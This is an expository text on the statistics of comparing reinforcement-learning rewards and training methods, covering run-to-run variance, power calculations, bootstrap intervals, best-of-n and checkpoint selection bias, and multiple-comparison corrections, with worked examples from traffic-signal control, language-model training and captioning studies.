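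In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained a language model with about 36 billion parameters to reason in Greek. They repeated the training three times, changing only the random seed.

| Seed | Share of Greek in the reasoning | Reasoning length (words) | Accuracy | Answers without the requested final line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 1.00 | 132 | 76.2 | 10% |
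| 43 | 1.00 | 148 | 68.7 | 41% |
| 44 | 1.00 | 152 | 76.4 | 3% |

All three models learned to reason in Greek, which was the purpose of the training, but their accuracy and answer format varied widely. The share of Greek had little room to vary, though, because it can't exceed 1.00. Kirouane and Petrocheilos consider the reasoning length better evidence of stability, but its standard deviation is 7 percent of its average, compared with 6 percent for accuracy. The length looks stable mainly because training cut it from about 1,010 words to about 150. A spread of 11 words is small compared with that drop, but a spread of 4.4 points in accuracy can hide any change the researchers were looking for.

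The traffic-signal experiment of Mundane and colleagues gives mixed evidence on whether scores vary more on rewards the agents were not trained on. Waiting time had a standard deviation of 0.5 seconds among agents trained to reduce it, 3.6 among agents trained on queue length, and 11.0 among agents trained on average speed. The standard deviation of queue length was similar in all three groups, at 2.1 vehicles among agents trained on it, 2.5 among those trained on waiting time, and 2.6 among those trained on average speed. In the captioning experiment of Rennie and colleagues, models trained on CIDEr varied less on METEOR than on CIDEr.

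Cross-scores can vary a great deal between training runs when the training reward doesn't determine the relevant behaviour, but much less when both metrics largely measure the same thing. Researchers therefore need a separate estimate of the spread for each column of the matrix.

### Testing the momentum reward

Mundane and colleagues trained three agents on each reward and concluded that their momentum reward, based on average speed, gave better results than the others. Its closest competitor was the reward for a fall in waiting time. To check whether three runs are enough to separate the two, we can use Welch's t-test, which does not assume that both groups have the same spread. The test divides the difference between the averages by its standard error:

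t = (x̄₁ − x̄₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here x̄ is a group's average, s its standard deviation and n its number of runs. For CO₂, the averages are 16.22 and 14.34 kg, with standard deviations of 1.78 and 0.67 kg. The difference is 1.88 kg and its standard error is 1.10 kg, so t is 1.7.

How large t must be depends on the *degrees of freedom*, which measure how much information the data contain about the spread. With v₁ = s₁²/n₁ and v₂ = s₂²/n₂, they are approximately

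(v₁ + v₂)² / (v₁²/(n₁ − 1) + v₂²/(n₂ − 1))

With many runs, a t of about 2 is significant at the 5 percent level, meaning that two equally good rewards would produce a t that large only 5 percent of the time. Three runs per reward give only two to four degrees of freedom, so the threshold is much higher.

| Measure | Momentum reward | Compared with | t | t needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles served | 664 ± 4 | 656 ± 9 (fall in waiting time) | 1.4 | 3.3 |
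| CO₂ (kg) | 14.3 ± 0.7 | 16.2 ± 1.8 (fall in waiting time) | 1.7 | 3.5 |
| Waiting (s) | 16.7 ± 11.0 | 4.4 ± 0.5 (fall in waiting time) | 1.9 | 4.3 |
| CO₂ (kg) | 14.3 ± 0.7 | 28.4 ± 0.1 (waiting time) | 35.8 | 4.2 |

None of the three differences between the momentum reward and its closest competitor reaches the threshold, and neither do the differences in queue length and travel time. The apparent conflict between low emissions and short waits, the only part of the trade-off that remained in this experiment, could therefore be due to chance. The result also doesn't show that the rewards are equally good, because the 95 percent confidence interval for CO₂ runs from 5.7 kg in favour of the momentum reward to 2.0 kg against it.

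The agents trained on waiting time emitted almost twice as much CO₂ as those trained on the momentum reward, and t is more than eight times the threshold. The momentum agents also emitted 2.5 kg less CO₂ than the agents trained on queue length. That difference gives a t of 3.5, slightly above the 3.0 needed, but it is one of fifteen comparisons a reader could make between the momentum reward and the other three rewards.

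Mundane and colleagues also write that the momentum reward gives more consistent results, citing its small spread in vehicles served and CO₂. Three runs give very little evidence about consistency. The competitor's CO₂ variance was about seven times as large, but with three runs per group, the ratio would have to be at least 39 to be significant at the 5 percent level. On waiting time, the momentum reward had a much larger spread than the competitor.

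These calculations treat each ± value as variation between trained agents, but part of it may come from differences in the simulated traffic. The two rule-based controllers need no training, yet their results vary too. Max Pressure, for example, served 348 ± 201 vehicles. Changing the seed must therefore have changed the traffic, and the published figures don't separate that effect from differences in training.

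### A spread from a single run

Mundane and colleagues describe the momentum reward's result in the second test, with mixed traffic, as "a single-seed run", but their table gives it as 519 ± 108 vehicles served and 12.5 ± 5.3 kg of CO₂ produced.

A single run can't have a spread between runs. The ± values might come from several evaluation episodes of one agent, or from evaluations at different points in its training. In either case, they don't measure how a second agent's results might differ. The sentence may also be wrong, and the researchers may have trained three agents, as in the first test.

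Even if they did train three, the results don't show a clear difference between the momentum reward and the reward for a fall in waiting time. The t value would be 0.9 for vehicles served and 0.05 for CO₂. The spread in CO₂ is 42 percent of the average, compared with 5 percent in the first test, so this experiment would need far more runs to detect the same percentage difference.

### Planning the number of runs

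Researchers can estimate how many runs they need before they start. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of σ between runs for both rewards, and the researchers train n runs on each. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of σ√(2/n). With enough runs, a test at the 5 percent level requires an observed difference of 1.96 standard errors. For an 80 percent chance of observing at least that much, the true difference Δ has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

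Δ = (1.96 + 0.84) · σ√(2/n)

Solving for n gives

n ≈ 15.7 · σ²/Δ²

The chance of detecting a true difference, here 80 percent, is called the test's *power*. Because the formula divides by Δ², detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs.

For the CO₂ comparison, Δ is 1.88 kg and σ, computed from the average of the two variances, is 1.34 kg, so the formula gives about 8 runs per reward. The formula treats σ as known, and having to estimate it raises the number to 9 or 10. Detecting the difference of 8 vehicles served would take at least 12 runs per reward.

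Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, applies the same formula to language models, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between runs. Detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 runs per method, a 3-point gain 44, and a 2-point gain about 100. Verma stresses that the standard deviation has to be measured between independent training runs. Using the variation between checkpoints of one run, or between samples of test questions, gives a meaningless answer.

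Estimating σ is itself difficult. Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimated it at 4.4 points from their three runs, but the 95 percent interval for the true value goes from 2.3 to 27.7. They calculate that they would need about 11 runs per method to detect their largest effect, 6.3 points, with 90 percent power. The same formula gives 3 runs if σ is 2.3 and about 400 if it is 27.7.

Using the difference from a small pilot study as Δ is also risky, because pilot studies that look promising often overstate the effect. A better choice is the smallest difference that would change a decision. For example, if a city would adopt a new controller only if it cut CO₂ by at least 10 percent, researchers can plan to detect a 10 percent difference.

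### Identical agents that looked different

Researchers have known about this problem since at least 2017, when many papers reported five runs or fewer. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained ten agents to control Cheetah, the simulated runner, using the same algorithm and settings but different seeds. They split the agents into two groups of five and averaged the learning curves in each group. The two averaged curves looked as if they came from different algorithms (t = −9.09, p = 0.0016). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there is no real difference.

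That p-value probably overstates how surprising the result was, because the test covered the whole course of training instead of only the final scores. Ten runs can be divided into two groups of five in 126 ways, so a random division will be the most lopsided one 0.8 percent of the time. Still, a reader who saw only the two curves would have believed in an improvement that didn't exist.

In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) give a similar example. They compared two sets of five runs of the same program on Cheetah and got a p-value of 0.031, which most researchers would call significant.

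Small samples can also hide real differences. Colas and colleagues compared two versions of an algorithm that explore in different ways. With five runs each, the averages were 3,523 and 4,905, but the p-value was 0.1. They calculated that a one-sided test would miss a true difference of this size 51 percent of the time with five runs and 19 percent of the time with ten. When they used ten runs each, the p-value fell to 0.0037.

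Later studies used far more runs to find out how many are enough. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, 2021) ran five algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games. Most published results on this benchmark came from three or five runs. Researchers usually summarised them by the median score across games, but Agarwal and colleagues found that comparing medians reliably takes 50 to 100 runs. Detecting an algorithm that was 25 percent better took about 25 runs, and detecting one that was 10 percent better took about 100.

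Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, ran eight algorithms in fourteen simple environments, about 334,000 times per combination, or some 37 million runs in total. They treated the resulting scores as the true distribution and drew smaller samples from it to simulate many research groups each doing the experiment. Finding the best algorithm could take 1,000 runs or more per combination, mainly because the top algorithms performed so similarly.

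### Bootstrap intervals

Many researchers report a *bootstrap* interval because it doesn't assume that scores follow a normal distribution. The method treats the observed runs as if they were the whole population. It draws thousands of new samples from them, each the same size as the original set and with repeats allowed, and records each sample's average. The interval spans the middle 95 percent of these averages.

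This fails with three runs. Suppose three robots score 2, 3 and 7 on care. There are 27 equally likely ways to draw three scores with replacement, and one of them is 2, 2, 2. An average of 2 therefore has a probability of 1/27, or 3.7 percent, which is more than the 2.5 percent that the interval leaves out at each end. The same is true of 7, 7, 7, so the 95 percent interval runs from the lowest score to the highest.

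If scores are equally likely to fall above or below the true average, there is a one in eight chance that all three fall above it and the same chance that all three fall below it. The interval therefore misses the true average 25 percent of the time instead of 5 percent. A t-based interval for the same three scores is much wider, from about −2.6 to 10.6. It assumes the scores are normally distributed, which can't be checked with three runs, but it accounts for the uncertainty in estimating the spread from so few scores.

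The problem shrinks with more runs, but studies differ on how many the bootstrap needs to be reliable. Colas and colleagues found that with five runs per group, the bootstrap declared identical algorithms different about 10 percent of the time, and they advise against using it with fewer than 20. Agarwal and colleagues found that ten runs were enough but three were not. Jordan and colleagues recommend at least 100.

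These recommendations apply to different calculations. Colas and colleagues compared algorithms on one task, while Agarwal and colleagues pooled 26 games, so ten runs gave them 260 scores. Jordan and colleagues required their intervals to be correct for all the algorithms at once, which depends on extreme scores that a small sample seldom contains. Comparing two rewards in one column of a matrix is most like the case Colas and colleagues studied.

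### The interquartile mean

Agarwal and colleagues recommend summarising scores by the *interquartile mean*, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the runs and averages the rest. If eight robots score 1, 2, 6, 6, 7, 8, 8 and 30 on care, the ordinary average is 8.5, higher than seven of the eight scores. The interquartile mean averages 6, 6, 7 and 8, which gives 6.75. One exceptional run can't distort it, and it needs far fewer runs than the median to detect a given improvement.

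In a cross-evaluation matrix, the lowest scores may be the most important ones. If two of eight robots regularly bump into people, the interquartile mean of the eight care scores leaves out those two. A company that plans to train one robot and use it needs to know how often training goes wrong. Chan and colleagues measure this risk by averaging the scores of the worst runs, and Jordan and colleagues use the ordinary mean partly because it includes poor results. If researchers publish every run's score, readers can calculate whichever summary they need.

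### One run fills a whole row

On the Atari benchmark, each game needs its own training run, so an unlucky run on one game has no effect on another. In a cross-evaluation matrix, however, a single run supplies a score in every column. If that run happens to produce a reckless robot, its speed score may be unusually high and its care score unusually low.

A bootstrap for a matrix of scores has to draw whole runs, with all their scores, because scores from the same run can be correlated. Suppose speed and care each have a standard deviation of 2 between runs, and a run that scores one point higher on speed scores one point lower on care. The total of the two scores is then the same for every run. Drawing speed and care separately would combine one run's speed with another run's care, and would give the total a standard deviation of 2.8. If care instead rose by one point with each point of speed,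 the total would have a standard deviation of 4, but separate draws would still give 2.8.

When scores are normalised, the program should also repeat the min-max scaling for each new sample, or the interval will leave out part of the uncertainty.

Summary measures for a whole matrix also rest on few observations. In the card environment, Habitats had higher behavioural diversity than direct mutation (0.67 ± 0.20 against 0.39 ± 0.27), but each method was run only three times, regardless of how many policies each matrix contained. Welch's t is 1.4, and significance at the 5 percent level would require about 2.9. Detecting a true difference of 0.28 with 80 percent power would take about 12 runs of each method.

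### Pairing runs

Researchers can sometimes reduce the number of runs by pairing them. They give one agent from each group the same starting weights or the same simulated traffic, then analyse the difference within each pair. If the paired scores have a correlation of ρ, the formula becomes

n ≈ 15.7 · (1 − ρ) · σ²/Δ²

A correlation of 0.5 halves the number of runs needed. Scoring all the policies on the same traffic is an easy way to get some correlation. Sharing a training seed may help less, because different rewards soon lead the agents to different experience.

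With very few runs, pairing can make a significant result harder to reach. Three pairs give two degrees of freedom, while two separate groups of three with equal spreads give four, so pairing raises the required t from 2.8 to 4.3. Pairing then helps only if the correlation is above roughly 0.6.

Bonin and colleagues used paired runs to test whether relabelling stored experience harms agents with several objectives. They trained 16 or 32 agents per condition and used the same seeds in each condition. In one part of the study, they report that 16 runs were enough to detect a difference of about one standard deviation, which agrees with the planning formula.

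They also required evidence that any effect was smaller than half a standard deviation before calling a change harmless, rather than treating a non-significant result as proof of no effect. Without pairing, 16 runs per condition are too few to show this, because a 90 percent interval, the usual choice for such a test, would extend about 0.6 standard deviations in each direction.

### Claims about several columns

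To claim that one reward produces better policies than another on every metric, researchers need evidence for each metric. If the test for each of four metrics has 80 percent power and the results are independent, all four tests succeed only 41 percent of the time. Raising that chance to 80 percent takes about 60 percent more runs. Scores from the same run are usually correlated, so fewer extra runs may be enough.

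A claim that one policy type dominates another is slightly weaker, since it allows ties. For metrics that might be tied, researchers can choose the largest loss they would accept and check that the confidence interval excludes anything worse. A trade-off claim needs support for both the gain and the loss. In the traffic experiment, the momentum reward led to lower emissions and longer waits than the reward for reducing waiting time, but neither difference passed the test.

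### What three runs can show

Three runs per reward are enough to detect very large effects. If the spreads are equal, a test has 80 percent power when the true difference is about three standard deviations. The agents trained on waiting time fail by far more than that.

Even this conclusion assumes something about the shape of the distribution. Chan and colleagues avoid such assumptions by using *permutation tests*, which shuffle the runs' labels and count how often the shuffled groups differ by at least as much as the original ones. Six runs can be labelled as two groups of three in 20 ways, and two of these separate the groups completely, one in each direction, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.10. With four runs per group it is 0.03, so this test needs at least four runs per group to produce a significant result.

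Three runs can easily miss an occasional failure. One of the three Greek models scored about 8 points lower than the others, and Kirouane and Petrocheilos suggest that roughly one run in three may fail this way. If so, a researcher who trains three models will see no failure 30 percent of the time. Even if none of the three runs fails, the true failure rate could be as high as 63 percent at the 95 percent confidence level.

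Some claims need only one run. If a single trained robot scores 9 on speed and 8 on care over enough deliveries, that combination is possible in this building. Finding out whether training usually produces such a robot would take more runs.

### When retraining is expensive

Developers of large language models often object that they can't afford to train a model ten times, so many repeat the evaluation instead, which is much cheaper. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine finished models 20 times each on mathematics problems, changing only the seed used to generate answers. Scores varied with a standard deviation of 5 to 15 percentage points. One of the tests, AIME 2024, has only 30 problems, so each correct answer adds 3.3 points.

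Improvements that several groups reported from reinforcement learning fell within the range of scores the original model got on repeated tests. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten evaluations on such small tests. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) uses 30 trials for each combination of model, method and task, partly because companies that sell access to models seldom let users fix the seed.

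These repeated evaluations amount to scoring more deliveries by the same robot. They measure how good a finished model is, which may be all a customer needs to choose between two models. But they can't show that one training method is better than another, because retraining could change the result by more than the difference between the methods.

Repeated training is less rare than the objection suggests. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) compared several 7-billion-parameter language models that differed only in their seed, and used the spread between them as the minimum that a better data set or setting would have to exceed. Developers can also start from one pretrained model and repeat only the later training, as Kirouane and Petrocheilos did. In their study, changing the seed moved accuracy by 7.7 points, more than any change to the data or training method, and they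 withdrew five conclusions as a result. This approach leaves out any variation that comes from pretraining.

Developers can also get more information from runs they would do anyway. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained 15 models with various data sets and methods. They compared the models that had a second training phase with those that didn't, and found a difference of 6.9 points (permutation p = 0.0008). This is smaller than the gap between their best and worst seeds, but it is an average over many independent runs, so chance is a much less likely explanation.

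Reducing the spread between runs can reduce the number of runs needed even more. Verma found that a model with 4-bit weights had about a third of the standard deviation of its 16-bit version. Because the number of runs depends on σ², this cut the requirement from 56 runs to about 7. A larger set of test questions also helps, but it reduces only the part of the measured spread that comes from testing. Smaller models take less compute to train repeatedly and can give a rough value for σ, although the spread may be different in the large model.

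If a developer can do only one run per reward, the results support a claim about those models, not about the rewards. Jordan and colleagues suggest asking different questions then. For example, researchers can save a model partway through training, continue briefly with one reward, measure the change in behaviour, and repeat from the same saved copy with another reward. Each short test uses a fraction of the compute of a full run, and repeating it from several saved points shows whether the immediate effect is consistent within that run.

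## How does picking the best run, checkpoint or metric distort the result?

If researchers train ten agents on each reward and report only the best one, every reward looks better than it usually is, and unreliable rewards gain more than reliable ones. Henderson and colleagues wrote in 2017 that selecting top runs was "not uncommon" in recent papers, and Colas and colleagues noted in 2018 that some papers averaged only their best runs. *Let's Play Again* (2019), a study of variation between Atari agents, explains that choosing a winner from many candidates biases the winner's score upward.

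### The best of n runs

Suppose the scores of separate training runs follow a normal distribution. The best of ten runs falls below a given value only if all ten do, so the probability is the single-run probability raised to the tenth power. Half the time, the best of ten lies beyond a point that only about 7 percent of single runs pass. On average, the best of n runs beats the mean by this many standard deviations:

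| Number of runs | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected gain | 0.85 | 1.03 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 2.51 |

Averaging the best five of ten runs is less extreme but still adds 0.74 standard deviations.

Because the gain is measured in standard deviations, selection can reverse a ranking. Suppose two rewards for a traffic signal produce these waiting times in seconds, where lower is better:

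| | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all runs | 9.0 | 10.0 |
| Standard deviation between runs | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Expected best of three | 8.6 | 8.3 |
| Expected best of ten | 8.2 | 6.9 |

A single agent trained on A beats a single agent trained on B 69 percent of the time. But if researchers train several agents on each and report only the best one, B looks better with three agents and much better with ten.

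Unequal effort causes a similar problem. If a team trains ten agents on its own reward and three on an equally good rival reward, the best of the ten will outscore the best of the three by about 0.7 standard deviations on average.

In the Manchester traffic study, Cabrejas Egea and colleagues chose the best of ten agents for each reward by waiting time, then compared the rewards on the same measure. The spread they published for each reward appears to show how the chosen agent's results varied between traffic scenarios, so readers can't tell how much the ten agents differed.

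Readers can still calculate how much the standard deviation between runs would have to differ for selection alone to explain a result. At high demand, the best agent trained on demand-adjusted speed beat the best one trained on queue length by 1.9 seconds. If the two rewards were equally good on average, selection would produce this gap with a standard deviation 1.2 seconds larger for the speed reward. The 41-second gap between speed and throughput would require a difference of 27 seconds, so selection is a much less likely explanation for that gap.

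Picking the best run also favours trained agents over the rule-based controllers, which had no training runs to choose from. At low demand, the best speed-trained agent beat the longest-queue rule by only 0.19 seconds. If the ten agents' results had a standard deviation of 0.12 seconds, the average agent would have been no better than the rule.

### When the best run is the right one to report

An engineer who plans to train ten controllers, test them and install one may care more about the best run than the average. In the example, this engineer should choose reward B if the differences between its agents are real. An engineer who can train only one controller should usually choose A.

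| Question | Suitable summary |
|---|---|
| Which reward produces better controllers on average? | Mean of all runs, with a confidence interval |
| What range of results should someone who trains one controller expect? | Tolerance interval |
| Which reward is better if we always train ten and keep the best? | Expected best of ten, estimated from all the runs |
| How good is the controller we chose? | Its average in fresh test episodes |

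Patterson and colleagues recommend tolerance intervals to readers who care about individual agents. A tolerance interval is meant to contain a chosen share of all agents, such as 90 percent, with a chosen confidence level. A confidence interval for the mean narrows as researchers add runs, but a tolerance interval stays wide if the agents differ in performance.

A batch of ten runs gives only one best-of-ten result. For reward B, that result would vary between batches with a standard deviation of about 1.2 seconds. Comparing the two rewards this way therefore requires more than one batch, or enough runs to estimate both distributions well.

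### Why the chosen run needs fresh episodes

A run can come first because its policy is good or because its test episodes were easy. Only the advantage of a better policy will carry over to new episodes. If σ_run and σ_ep are again the standard deviations between runs and between episodes, and each policy plays m test episodes, the observed scores have a standard deviation of

s = √(σ_run² + σ_ep²/m)

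With e_n as the expected gain from the table, the winner's observed score is e_n·s above average. Its true advantage is smaller:

real gain = e_n · σ_run² / s

The delivery robots in the previous section had a σ_run of 2 and a σ_ep of 10. If the company picks the best of ten robots by care score, the gain depends on the number of test deliveries.

| Deliveries per robot | Apparent gain | Real gain | Lost on fresh deliveries |
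|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.76 | 1.65 | 4.11 |
| 100 | 3.44 | 2.75 | 0.69 |
| 10,000 | 3.08 | 3.07 | 0.01 |

With few deliveries, most of the apparent gain is luck, and the company is more likely to pick the wrong robot. Testing the winner again gives an unbiased score but doesn't correct the choice if the company has already rejected a better robot.

Cabrejas Egea and Connaughton (2020) came closer to this procedure in *Assessment of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Modal Urban Traffic Control*, a second Manchester study, which included pedestrians. They trained ten agents on each of 30 rewards, chose the agent that performed best against the rule-based controllers, and then scored it on 100 copies of each of three scenarios. They don't say whether they used new traffic for the scoring, which would be necessary to remove the effect of luck in the selection.

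In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) found that picking the best of ten configurations of an ordinary classifier by test score raised the reported score by an average of 0.04, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Roth attributes 88 percent of that gain to noise with 2,000 rows of data, but only 10 percent with 10,000 rows.

Roth's estimate assumes that classifiers differing only in their random seed are equally good, which is often untrue of reinforcement-learning agents. *RLDiscover* (Li, Ge et al., 2026) used language models to improve learning algorithms and trained one of the resulting programs three times on a robot task. The returns were 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9, compared with an average of 6.8 for the original algorithm. The new average of 964.7 is 141 times as high, but two of the three agents did worse than the old average. The program may still be useful to someone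 who can train several agents and keep the best one, but training a single agent will probably give a disappointing result.

### Choosing by one reward shifts the others

Picking a run by its score on one reward also changes its expected scores on the others. If rewards i and j have a correlation of ρ between runs, choosing the best of n runs on i shifts the expected score on j by

ρ · e_n · σ_j

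where σ_j is the standard deviation on reward j. Suppose speed and care each have a standard deviation of 2 between speed-trained robots, with a correlation of −0.5. The fastest of ten robots will be 3.1 points above average on speed and 1.5 points below average on care. If researchers fill each row of a cross-evaluation matrix with the run that did best on its own reward, the table will then exaggerate the conflict. With a positive correlation, it would make the rewards look more compatible with a high score on both than a typical run is.

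The captioning model that Rennie and colleagues trained on CIDEr was the best of four runs, and they don't say how many runs they trained on each of the other three metrics. The distortion is probably small, because the model led the next-best model by 8.6 CIDEr points. Taking the best of four runs would have added only about 0.3 points if the model's scores varied as little between runs as those of their larger network.

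In *Discourse-Aware Neural Rewards for Coherent Text Generation*, Bosselut, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2018) were more careful to separate model selection from scoring. They trained models to write recipes, using rewards that included word overlap with a human recipe and a learned measure of whether the steps were in a sensible order. For each order-based reward, they kept the model with the highest average reward on a development set of 1,000 recipes, then scored it on 1,000 others. For a mixed reward, they selected the model using a combined score of its two parts.

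This rule keeps the other metrics out of the choice, and testing on new recipes removes the benefit of a lucky result on the development set. For the baselines, Bosselut and colleagues tried several settings and reported the "best performing configurations" without stating which metric they used to choose them. The extra tuning probably helped the baselines, which would make the comparison less favorable to the researchers' own rewards.

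### Pareto fronts from the best seed

Zhao, Che and colleagues (2026), in *Population-Free Pareto Tracking for Sample-Efficient Multi-Policy MORL*, trained simulated robots on conflicting goals such as speed and energy use. Their plots show each algorithm's Pareto front from its best random seed, while their main table gives the average *hypervolume* over five runs. Hypervolume is the size of the region of score combinations that the front matches or beats.

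On a two-goal walking task, two older algorithms, PGMORL and PA2D-MORL, had average hypervolumes of 1.11 ± 0.25 and 1.31 ± 0.09 (in tens of millions). If the best seed is the one with the largest hypervolume, the expected best of five is about 1.40 for PGMORL and 1.41 for PA2D-MORL. A plot of the best seeds would hide most of the difference in their averages. The new method averaged 2.04 ± 0.10, so it leads whether averages or best seeds are compared.

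A best-seed plot can show which score combinations an algorithm has reached. But even a front from one seed involves selection, because the algorithm discards every policy that another appears to dominate. If it estimates the scores from a few episodes, policies that got lucky in those episodes are more likely to survive, which moves the front outward. Researchers can correct this by scoring the surviving policies again in new episodes.

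### Checkpoints within one run

Developers also choose between *checkpoints*, copies of a model saved at different points in training. Checkpoints from one run resemble each other, so choosing among them usually gains less than choosing among separate runs. If every pair has a correlation of ρ, the expected gain is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With ten checkpoints, a correlation of 0.9 reduces the expected gain from 1.54 standard deviations to 0.49.

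Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested how much of this gain remains on new questions. They trained language models on example answers, chose checkpoints using one set of questions and scored them on another. In their original 75 runs, the best and worst checkpoints typically differed by 3.5 percentage points, which suggests that careful selection could be worthwhile.

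In 60 of the runs, all on mathematics, they chose the checkpoint with the most correct answers on about 310 questions. Choosing this way beat choosing by validation loss, a measure of how improbable the reference answers are under the model, by 0.71 points. But it beat keeping the last checkpoint by only 0.01 points, with a 95 percent interval from −0.33 to 0.35. They repeated the comparison on 12 new runs with commonsense questions, fixing every choice before seeing the test results. The gain over the last checkpoint was 0.09 points, and the interval again included zero.

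Chang and colleagues also describe a way to measure the bias from choosing a checkpoint and scoring it on the same questions. They split the questions into two halves, choose a checkpoint using one half, and compare its gain over the last checkpoint on that half with its gain on the other. Repeating this with many random splits gives the average inflation from selection.

Keeping the last checkpoint may work less well in reinforcement learning. When a policy exploits a flawed reward model, its true quality can peak early and then fall, so the last checkpoint may be one of the worst. A good selection rule then helps more, but it requires a reliable score.

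### When a held-out judge makes the choice

A held-out judge gives a fair test only while nobody uses its scores to make decisions. If a developer trains ten policies and keeps the one the judge scores highest, the judge becomes part of the optimisation. It selects among policies the way a reward model selects among answers in best-of-n sampling.

Suppose the policies' true quality and the judge's errors are independent, each with a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest-scoring of ten policies then scores about 2.2 points above average, but only half of that gain is real quality, as in the earlier example with two judges.

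Testing the chosen policy on new questions won't remove this bias if the judge makes the same mistake about that policy every time. For example, a judge that favours a confident tone will keep overrating a confident policy. The same bias builds up when developers keep changing the training reward in response to disappointing held-out scores, even if they never add the judge's score to the reward.

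*PragReST* (2026), which trains language models to understand implied meaning, chooses checkpoints using the training reward. It applies the same judge and scoring rule to new questions, none of which appear in the four test benchmarks. This selection gives the training judge's errors a little more influence, but it does not use the benchmarks.

*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) splits its evaluation data into one part for choosing settings and checkpoints and another for reporting results. This keeps the reported score from being inflated by checkpoints that happened to do well on the prompts used to choose them. But on the chat task, the same reward model scores both parts, so any general error in it affects both the choice and the final score.

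### Too many comparisons

Researchers can also bias a result by choosing which metrics to emphasise after seeing the scores. Roth compared two types of classifier on 100 data sets, using six standard metrics. The choice of metric changed which classifier won on 31 percent of the data sets.

With five training rewards, a cross-evaluation matrix has 20 cross-scores. Suppose researchers test each one against the score of an untrained policy, and training on one reward has no effect on any other. At the 5 percent level, they should expect one false difference. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 64 percent. Comparing every pair of policies in all five columns takes 50 tests. Twenty of these include the policy trained on that column's reward, so a difference there is real. The other 30 should produce 1.5 false differences on average.

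Even without formal tests, a method that is no better than its rivals will often lead on some metric. If four equally good methods are compared on five independent metrics, each has a 76 percent chance of leading on at least one and a 37 percent chance of leading on at least two. These chances are smaller when the metrics are correlated, but a researcher who highlights only the metrics on which a method leads can still usually find one.

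The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 20 tests, a p-value must be below 0.0025 instead of 0.05. This limits the chance of finding any false difference to at most 5 percent, however the tests are correlated. It also makes real differences harder to detect, so keeping 80 percent power takes about 90 percent more runs.

Roth uses a less strict method from Benjamini and Hochberg, which limits the expected share of false results among those declared significant. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m, and declares the first k results significant. Suppose the three smallest of 20 p-values are 0.001, 0.004 and 0.007, and the rest are above 0.05. The first three limits are 0.0025, 0.005 and 0.0075, so all three results pass, while only the first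 passes under Bonferroni. The standard guarantee assumes that the tests are independent or positively related in a particular way, which may not hold when the scores on conflicting rewards come from one training run.

### Fixing the metrics and publishing every column

Researchers can avoid much of this correction by naming one main metric before training begins. They also need to fix the number of runs, the rule for choosing checkpoints and the summary they will report, because each choice left open gives them another chance to pick a favourable result. Roth recorded predictions for 13 experiments before collecting the data, and ten of them held. He also divided the data sets into two groups, using one to form hypotheses and the other to test them. Researchers comparing rewards could likewise look for interesting cross-scores in half of their training runs and test those in the other half.

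A metric chosen in advance can miss a side effect that nobody expected, so the other metrics still matter. In the second Manchester study, agents trained to reduce total delay gave vehicles the shortest average wait of any controller at normal demand, 6.39 seconds, but left pedestrians waiting an average of 850 seconds. Cabrejas Egea and Connaughton published both figures. If they had reported only vehicle waits, this reward would have looked like the best choice.

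Bosselut and colleagues published all nine of their automatic metrics. The model trained on BLEU-1, which measures single-word overlap, led on two of them. A model trained on the order of the steps led on three, and a model trained on both order and BLEU-4 led on four. Anyone who saw only the two BLEU scores would pick the BLEU-1 model, even though an order-trained model led on each of the six metrics for cooking actions and their effects.

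In a separate test on 100 recipes, human judges slightly preferred the BLEU-1 model to the mixed-reward model on both fluency and order of actions. Bosselut and colleagues then looked separately at long recipes, where the mixed-reward model was narrowly ahead on order of actions. Looking at long recipes fits their aim of improving coherence in long texts, but choosing a subgroup after seeing the overall result is another form of selection. A new set of long recipes would provide a fairer test.
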